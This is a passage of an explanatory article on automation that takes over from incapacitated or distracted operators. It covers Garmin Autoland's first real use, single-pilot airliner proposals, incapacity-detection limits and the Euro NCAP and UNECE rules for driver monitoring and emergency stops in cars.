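A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button in the cockpit. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024, *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*). The system prompts the pilot before treating a lack of response as incapacity. In pressurized aircraft, a loss of cabin pressure can trigger an automatic descent to an altitude where people can breathe, after which Autoland can start. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel Autoland at any time by disconnecting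 the autopilot.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on December 20, 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that two pilots were repositioning a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically when the cabin air became too thin. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

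The automated radio messages reported an incapacitated pilot, but both pilots were conscious. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots had deliberately left Autoland engaged, citing "conservative judgement" and the crew's emergency authority (AIN, 2026). The company also said the messages about incapacitation were a normal part of the system's alerts.

Garmin confirmed that this was the first use of Autoland in a real emergency, according to King Air Magazine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked into the event and initially said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the emergency system had activated (quoted in Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*).

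The system's sensors correctly measured that cabin pressure had fallen to a level at which people without oxygen soon become unable to fly. But they could not detect that the pilots had put on their masks in time, so the system wrongly treated the pilots as incapacitated. A radio message reporting only the loss of cabin pressure and an automatic landing would have been accurate whether or not the pilots were conscious.

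The pilots also had good reason not to cancel. Roelen and colleagues list oxygen shortage among the causes of subtle incapacitation, in which a person's alertness and judgment decline, sometimes without the person noticing. Pilots who have just lost cabin pressure may therefore feel fit to fly when they are not. This crew could have cancelled Autoland at any point before touchdown but chose not to. The flight showed that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but not that its automatic trigger can recognize a pilot who has collapsed.

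### Why these systems can act without consent

In the Army's experiment, forced handoffs left pilots less aware of which tasks the machine was doing. Auto GCAS also forces a handoff, but only for one maneuver that lasts a few seconds. The pilot gets the aircraft back wings-level and climbing, and has little to catch up on.

The pilot's condition also hardly matters when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Half a second before it is too late to pull up, a conscious pilot who has not yet reacted is about as likely to crash as an unconscious one. Under the earlier threshold rule for handovers, the machine should then act no matter how likely the pilot is to be fine. A loss of cabin pressure is less certain, as the King Air flight showed, because pilots with working masks may be able to fly.

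The takeover must also end somewhere safe. Autoland does this by landing the aircraft. Auto GCAS only gains time, which is enough for a pilot who has fainted under g-forces and will soon wake up, but not for one who has had a stroke and still cannot land.

Autoland ends more safely than a pull-up, but more can go wrong because it has to choose an airport and fly an approach through whatever weather and traffic are there. Being able to cancel it is therefore more important, and there are usually minutes in which to do so.

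### Comparing the pilot's gaze with a neural network's

Air-Guardian, an experimental system from MIT, is designed to intervene before a flight becomes dangerous. Yin, Chahine and colleagues describe it in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (2023). A neural network computes its own steering commands from camera images while the pilot flies. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking, and an algorithm called VisualBackProp identifies the parts of the image that most influenced the network's output. This produces two attention maps, one for the pilot and one for the network. The pilot makes the control decisions while the maps are similar, and the network takes over when they differ.

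The researchers tested Air-Guardian with a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a real quadcopter drone. They report that it made flights less risky and reached target points more often, and that it was particularly useful when too much information distracted the pilot. But some of the pilots' attention maps came from neural networks trained to imitate people. Tests with those maps show how the rule for sharing control behaves, but can't show whether a real pilot's gaze indicates a need for help.

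Gaze is an ambiguous sign of attention. The maps would match if a pilot stared at a mountain while thinking about something else, but would differ if the pilot looked down, quite properly, at an engine warning. Eye tracking also does not capture peripheral vision or memory, so a pilot who checked the runway two seconds ago may seem to have ignored it. Roelen and colleagues add that sunglasses, changing light and drooping eyelids interfere with eye tracking, and that a fixed camera cannot track the eyes when the pilot turns away.

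The rule also assumes that the network is attending to the right thing. If the network reacts to a cloud shadow while the pilot watches another aircraft, the disagreement shifts control to the network even though the pilot is right. The Dutch warship system had the same weakness, because it counted every disagreement with the machine against the officer. A difference in attention is not a danger in itself, and steering has no natural end. Air-Guardian therefore lacks most of what justifies a forced takeover by Auto GCAS, and would need much stronger evidence that its interventions are correct.

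### One pilot at the controls of an airliner

Incapacity is a more direct concern in airliners, because manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. EU rules currently require two pilots at the controls of all jet airliners, and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of the arrangement.

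EASA commissioned a research project, led by NLR, to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude that equivalent safety cannot be demonstrated in some situations. Detecting that a pilot is incapacitated is one of the main obstacles.

At present, the other pilot detects incapacitation. In a 1971 simulator study, crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes, averaging 90 seconds, to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. A co-pilot can notice closed eyes, pale skin or an illogical input, and can then ask a question. Crews also have a rule to suspect incapacitation if a colleague twice fails to respond appropriately. Zon and Roelen conclude that current sensors cannot match a co-pilot's accuracy.

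Roelen and colleagues warn that a monitor tuned to avoid false alarms may respond only after the pilot has been asleep or dead for several minutes. They estimate that sudden, complete incapacitation happens at most about once per million flight hours among pilots aged 55 to 64. If a monitor gave one false alarm every 10,000 flight hours, it would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case.

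Simpler systems track what the pilot does. Boeing's version displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE" if nobody has touched certain switches or used the radio for a set time. But a healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long stretches of a cruise. Airbus developed a similar monitor in the early 2000s, and a study on 28 flights found that pilot inputs alone were not enough to assess fatigue reliably. Trains use a dead man's switch, which the driver must keep operating, but in the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, the foot pedal stayed active although the driver was incapacitated.

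### Partial incapacity is the harder problem

Roelen and colleagues argue that undetected incapacity should count as a major failure, which the certification rules allow no more than about once per 100,000 flight hours. By that measure, sudden collapse is not the main difficulty, because if it happens once per million hours, an aircraft with no monitor would already meet the limit.

Partial and subtle incapacity is far more common. In a survey of 6,300 pilots for the same report, respondents reported taking control because of a colleague's subtle incapacitation about once every 1,667 flight hours on average. At that rate, a monitor could miss no more than one case in 60 and stay within the limit. The survey probably exaggerates the rate, because pilots chose whether to answer and one of them reported almost 100 such events per year of experience. But even if the true rate were ten times lower,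 the monitor could miss only about one case in six, and sensors are worst at detecting subtle cases.

Pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other type of incapacity, in 39% of the usable answers. A monitor that responded to fatigue would only have to wake the other pilot, since the autopilot would already be flying. Some false alarms would be acceptable because this response is mild, but each one would interrupt the rest that the arrangement is meant to provide.

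A pilot who has just woken up may not be ready to fly either. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery poorly. During that time, the aircraft might have to operate without the pilot's help. Roelen and colleagues write that it would need to descend automatically if it lost cabin pressure, follow instructions to avoid other aircraft, and deal with an engine fire. Above 35,000 feet, people can act effectively for only about 15 seconds after a rapid loss of pressure. Airbus, Dassault and Garmin already offer automatic emergency descents, which respond to cabin pressure and don't need to detect the pilot's condition.

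An automatic descent could help even with two pilots on board, because lack of oxygen can incapacitate both, as it did in the Helios Airways accident of 2005. A crash like Germanwings in 2015, a pilot's suicide, is harder to prevent. Automatic ground avoidance might stop a deliberate descent, but not if the pilot can override it.

### Manufacturers, unions and EASA's position in 2026

Manufacturers argue that existing automation, combined with new systems, procedures and training, can make it safe to have one pilot at the controls in cruise. Airbus also says crews could organize their time in the cockpit better. The simulator results give the manufacturers some support, because crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting when it broke out. But few people took part, and crews found it hard to work as a team again after the interruption. In another experiment,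 a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all their planned systems. The project therefore shows that equivalent safety has not been proven, but not whether better equipment could achieve it.

Pilots' unions want to keep the two-pilot rule. The International Transport Workers' Federation announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, published on December 6, 2026, that it had joined their campaign. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and can take over if one is incapacitated. The unions also describe the plan to change the rule as cost-cutting. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says the plan is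 meant to extend the limits on flying time by giving pilots longer rests on board. Zon and Roelen assume that those limits will stay the same, so they expect no economic benefit from longer duty periods. Much of the commercial case may therefore depend on a change to the limits that regulators have not proposed.

In January 2025, EASA postponed its target for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) concerns smaller crews. The agency wants to first introduce what it calls smart-cockpit technology, including systems that monitor pilots for alertness and incapacity, in aircraft that still have two pilots. EASA says any later move to smaller crews will depend on data and experience from those flights.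 With a second pilot present, researchers could check each alarm against what the other pilot saw, and a missed case would be much less likely to cause an accident.

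## Cars that stop when the driver does not respond

Many new cars have a camera near the steering wheel that tracks the driver's eyes and head, whereas Auto GCAS and Autoland do not measure the pilot's state. If the driver's eyes close or stay off the road too long, the car warns the driver, and some cars then slow down and stop by themselves.

Safety ratings give manufacturers a strong reason to fit these systems. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, raised the points available for driver monitoring from two to 25 in 2026, according to Auto Express. Manufacturers can forgo these points, but their cars must meet UN regulations, which come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), to be approved in the countries that apply them.

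### From closed eyes to a standstill

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) classifies a sleeping driver by how long their eyes stay closed. One to two seconds counts as a microsleep, and to meet all the criteria, the car must immediately give a visual warning together with a sound or vibration. After three seconds the driver counts as asleep, and after six as unresponsive.

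The emergency function, which steers and brakes the car to a safe stop, must start within five seconds after the urgent warnings begin. If the warnings begin only when the driver counts as unresponsive, the car takes over at most 11 seconds after the driver's eyes close, after traveling up to 330 meters. Braking at 4 m/s², it then needs another 7.5 seconds and about 110 meters to stop.

The sequence is similar if the driver's eyes are open but not on the road. The car issues a warning when the driver looks away for three to four seconds, and treats the driver as unresponsive if they do not look back within three more seconds.

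The emergency function can start even if the driver was steering by hand, so the car may go from doing almost none of the driving to all of it. The function ends as soon as the driver responds. Euro NCAP's definition covers steering, slowing and stopping the car, but not calling for help, though some manufacturers add an automatic call.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assisted driving, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it constantly. This is Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The car must monitor the driver's hands and gaze. It first prompts the driver to look at the road. If the driver does not respond, it repeats the prompt more forcefully, then prompts the driver to take control, and finally stops. The driver can override or switch off the system at any time. If the car begins such a stop more than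 once, the driver cannot use the system again until the car is restarted.

The table compares these limits with those for automated lane keeping, in which the car does the driving.

| | Euro NCAP, eyes closed | UN rule for assisted driving, eyes off the road | UN rule for automated lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | After 1–2 seconds | After 5 seconds at most | When the driver has shown too few signs of being available for 30 seconds |
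| Next step | Driver counts as unresponsive after 6 seconds | Stronger warning within 3 more seconds | Demand to take over within 15 more seconds |
| Car begins to stop | Within 5 seconds of the start of the urgent warnings | Within 10 seconds of the stronger warning | No sooner than 10 seconds after the demand |
| Total if each step takes as long as allowed | 11 seconds | 18 seconds | 55 seconds or more |

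At 108 km/h, an assisted car can travel 540 meters in those 18 seconds with nobody supervising it. The limit is a compromise, because drivers who were only looking for a road sign would also exceed a shorter one.

### When the car has to judge the driver

Automated lane keeping is conditional automation (Level 3), so the driver may do something else but must take over when asked. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows it at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

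Adaptive automation usually estimates the operator's state to decide whether the machine should take over a task, as in the earlier cases. Here the machine is already driving and must determine whether the driver is fit to take over. If the driver is impaired, the machine keeps control, but under this regulation only until it has stopped the car.

The car checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver can reach. If it has not detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the driver then does nothing for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand, a formal request to take over. It issues the demand without this delay if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

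During the demand, the car keeps driving but switches off any entertainment on its own screens. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car begins a minimum risk maneuver. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, a car that used all 55 seconds would drive itself for about two kilometers before it began to slow.

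Even when a driver seems unable to take over, the car first signals them to do so. This is a reasonable test, because a quick response is better evidence than a blink that someone is there and awake. But it doesn't show whether they can drive well, since a drunk driver can also blink, move and take hold of the wheel.

A driver who has just woken up poses a similar problem, because the grogginess that affects pilots after sleep probably affects drivers too. Euro NCAP classifies sleep as a state from which a driver can recover only with time outside the driving session, yet a response from the driver is enough to end its emergency function. Under the lane-keeping regulation, a driver can normally take back control at once by holding the wheel and steering.

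There is a good argument for letting the driver take over anyway, because the camera may be wrong or the driver may have seen something the car has not. Euro NCAP's criteria include a partial safeguard. After the car detects sleep, it must either keep its collision warnings or automatic braking more sensitive, or keep its steering and speed assistance on, until the journey ends or the system determines that the driver has recovered. The driver cannot cancel this manually. UNECE also lets a car delay handing back control during an emergency maneuver until the risk of collision has passed.

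### What affects a takeover

A driver can grab the steering wheel within ten seconds, but also has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. Researchers therefore measure both how soon people take over and how well they drive afterwards. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) reviews research in which traffic density affected both measures, while fog had no significant effect.

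The same review gives reasons to expect that drivers will often be badly prepared. With automation, they are drowsier, have lower situation awareness and spend more time on other things. Automation may not make the job easier either, since a 2025 analysis of earlier experiments found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partially automated driving.

A car could give an unprepared driver more time. Jeevanandam and Jain, who developed the set-based estimator of driver state, suggest that people who trust the automation too much may need an earlier request. The car can't warn of a hazard before it has information about it, but other vehicles or roadside equipment could report an obstruction before the car's own sensors detect it.

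Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for automated driving on June 24, 2026, and that they also cover driverless cars. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a person as a fallback must verify that person's readiness before it transfers control, and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. Whether this is stricter than the older check depends on what counts as readiness, since a test that a driver could pass by blinking and nodding would be little improvement.

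### Distracted drivers did not use more automation

A driver can also choose more automation when the work gets hard. Halin and colleagues tested whether distracted drivers do this with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead.

Twenty-nine people each drove the same route in a simulator six times, through a small town and then along a three-lane highway. Each drive took about eight minutes, and they could switch the cruise control on and off whenever they liked. The researchers varied the traffic and added roadworks at the hardest level. In half the drives, a voice asked participants to add pairs of two-digit numbers, to imitate a demanding conversation.

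| | Light traffic | Heavier traffic | Heavier traffic and roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with cruise control on, not distracted | 51.6% | 50.3% | 43.3% |
| Time with cruise control on, distracted | 53.4% | 49.8% | 41.7% |
| Difficulty of driving safely (1–7), not distracted | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Difficulty of driving safely (1–7), distracted | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Participants used cruise control significantly less in the roadworks condition than in light traffic. Distracting them with sums made no difference to how much they used it. Averaged over the three levels, cruise control was on 48.4% of the time without the sums and 48.3% with them, although participants found it clearly harder to drive safely while doing the sums.

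This fits Rouse's case for an aid that starts the change itself. If distracted drivers need more automation, they may not get it from a car that relies on them to switch it on. But only 29 people took part, and some never used cruise control in the roadworks while others used it about 70% of the time. The simulator's brake pedal also did nothing while cruise control was on, which may have discouraged people from using cruise control in dense traffic, whether or not they were distracted.

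The experiment did not test whether distracted drivers would benefit from more automation. Halin and colleagues think that adapting automation automatically might improve driving, but their participants did not drive worse when distracted, on the measures used, and they held a steadier position in the lane. In heavier traffic without cruise control, their side-to-side variation was 0.70 meters while they did sums, compared with 0.86 when they were not distracted. A system triggered by unsteady steering would therefore have missed the distraction. The researchers did not test how quickly people reacted to a sudden hazard, which is where distraction would probably do the most harm.

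Drivers also kept their lane more steadily when cruise control was on, except at the hardest level, where the difference was not significant. Some of this advantage may come from the road rather than from cruise control, because drivers preferred to use it on the highway and avoided it near traffic lights.

The speed results depend on how much tolerance above the limit is allowed. Drivers stayed within the limit 92 to 95% of the time without cruise control and only 39 to 77% of the time with it, because the system often ran slightly over its set speed or the driver had set it slightly too high. With a 5% tolerance, drivers did better with cruise control, staying within the limit at least 98% of the time in every condition. A performance trigger with no tolerance would have classified the use of cruise control as bad driving.

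The roadworks are the hardest case to design for. Participants reported the most difficulty there when distracted, which is a reason to give them more help. But with this cruise control they had to lower the set speed to 70 km/h by hand, so a car that switched it on for them would have given them another thing to remember. The car would need to consider both the driver's state and the road, as Halin and colleagues recommend, and offer help that suits the location.

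### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A driver adding numbers can look straight ahead the whole time. UNECE acknowledges in its regulation on assisted driving that monitoring systems currently cannot directly assess this kind of mental disengagement. Euro NCAP scores three kinds of distraction, all based on where the driver looks: one long look away, repeated glances away that total ten seconds within half a minute, and looking at a phone.

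The camera can also be wrong about what it does measure. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024), a draft that the current version has replaced, gave a system full points for sleep if it detected 50% of cases, and for unresponsive drivers if it detected 90%. The draft listed no maximum rate of false alarms, but it required a minimum level of user acceptance in everyday driving. Under the current protocol, manufacturers report their detection rates, and laboratories spot-check some of the claims.

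Low detection targets make it easier to avoid false alarms, which annoy drivers and lead them to switch systems off. Euro NCAP tries to prevent this by requiring monitoring to be on at the start of every journey and to take more than a single quick push to turn off.

A better remedy is to respond to weak evidence in ways the driver hardly notices, so that little is lost if the driver was attentive after all. For a glance at a mirror, Euro NCAP awards points if the car's collision warning or automatic braking acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver, which is six meters of road at 108 km/h. It awards none for a warning about the glance itself.

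The warnings also filter out false alarms before the car stops. Suppose the camera wrongly classifies an alert driver as unresponsive once in 100 hours, and alert drivers fail to react to the warnings one time in 1,000. The car would then make a needless stop once in 100,000 hours. Needless stops would be more frequent if the same fault affected both steps. For example, if the camera misreads a driver's eyes, looking at the road as instructed may not clear the warning, and the driver would then have to take control or switch the assistance off.

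### Sunglasses, tape and weights

Euro NCAP expects monitoring to work through lightly tinted glasses and face masks, but not necessarily through very dark sunglasses, under a hat or behind a long fringe. If one of these disables the monitoring, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds. A driver who tapes over the camera would presumably get a similar message, and could go on driving by hand without any monitoring.

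The UN rules make it harder to evade monitoring once automation is on. An assisted-driving system may become active only if it can monitor the driver, and it must not steer the car out of its lane while it has temporarily lost track of the driver's gaze. With automated lane keeping, a car that can no longer monitor at least two signs that the driver is available must warn the driver, then demand a takeover within 15 seconds. A driver who covers the camera may therefore lose the use of the automation.

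Faking a sign of availability is harder to deal with than hiding one. A weight on the steering wheel can pass for a hand if the car only measures force on the wheel. Monitoring the driver's gaze as well makes this trick less useful, and requiring two separate signs of availability makes the car harder to fool with a single prop. UNECE requires manufacturers of assisted-driving systems to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse but does not list the tricks they must defeat.

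### Stopping in a live lane

A car's emergency maneuver may end in the middle of a highway, whereas Emergency Autoland ends on a runway. ISO (2024), the international standards body, distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. Euro NCAP accepts either, and it also allows the car to slow to below 10 km/h instead of stopping.

Suppose the car stops just past a bend, where the next driver can see it from only 100 meters away. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 meters to stop. That driver would hit the stationary car at about 56 km/h.

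If a driver falls asleep while steering by hand, stopping in the lane is still usually better than letting the car leave the road at full speed. But if the camera mistakes an awake driver for a sleeping one, the stop creates a new danger. Under the threshold rule for handovers, a car should therefore need stronger evidence to stop in a live lane than to pull onto an empty shoulder.

To reach the shoulder, a car must check the lanes beside and behind it. UNECE requires an assisted car to be able to change lanes during an emergency stop on a highway only if its system can propose or start lane changes in normal driving. A car with automated lane keeping must choose the stopping place that reduces risk most under the circumstances, but one that cannot change lanes may stop where it is.

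A car that can change lanes may do so with less margin during a minimum risk maneuver. In a normal lane change, it must leave an approaching vehicle a gap of at least one second and must not make that vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s². When it moves to a slower lane or the shoulder during a minimum risk maneuver, it should aim for a gap of at least half a second and braking of no more than 3.7 m/s². The regulation allows this somewhat greater risk to other drivers to avoid leaving a stationary car in their way.

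UN negotiators are still working out details of the risk mitigation function, an emergency stop for assisted cars. They added it to the steering regulation in 2021 with seven votes in favor, none against and 27 abstentions, according to UNECE (2021). In UNECE's *UN R79* (2025), France proposed that manufacturers provide an objective way to determine when the function starts. Without one, a tester cannot check whether the warnings came early enough. Another proposal, UNECE's *UN R79* (2026), would treat the signal that turns on the hazard lights as the start and require it to come at least five seconds after the warning.

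Track tests can check such timings, but only records from real roads can show how often the cars stop for drivers who are fine. The regulations adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor and report how automated vehicles perform after they go on sale, according to UN News (2026). The usefulness of those reports will depend on which events they include. The regulation on assisted driving defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that leaves someone needing medical help or sets off devices such as airbags. A needless stop in a traffic lane would not meet that definition if other drivers avoided the car.
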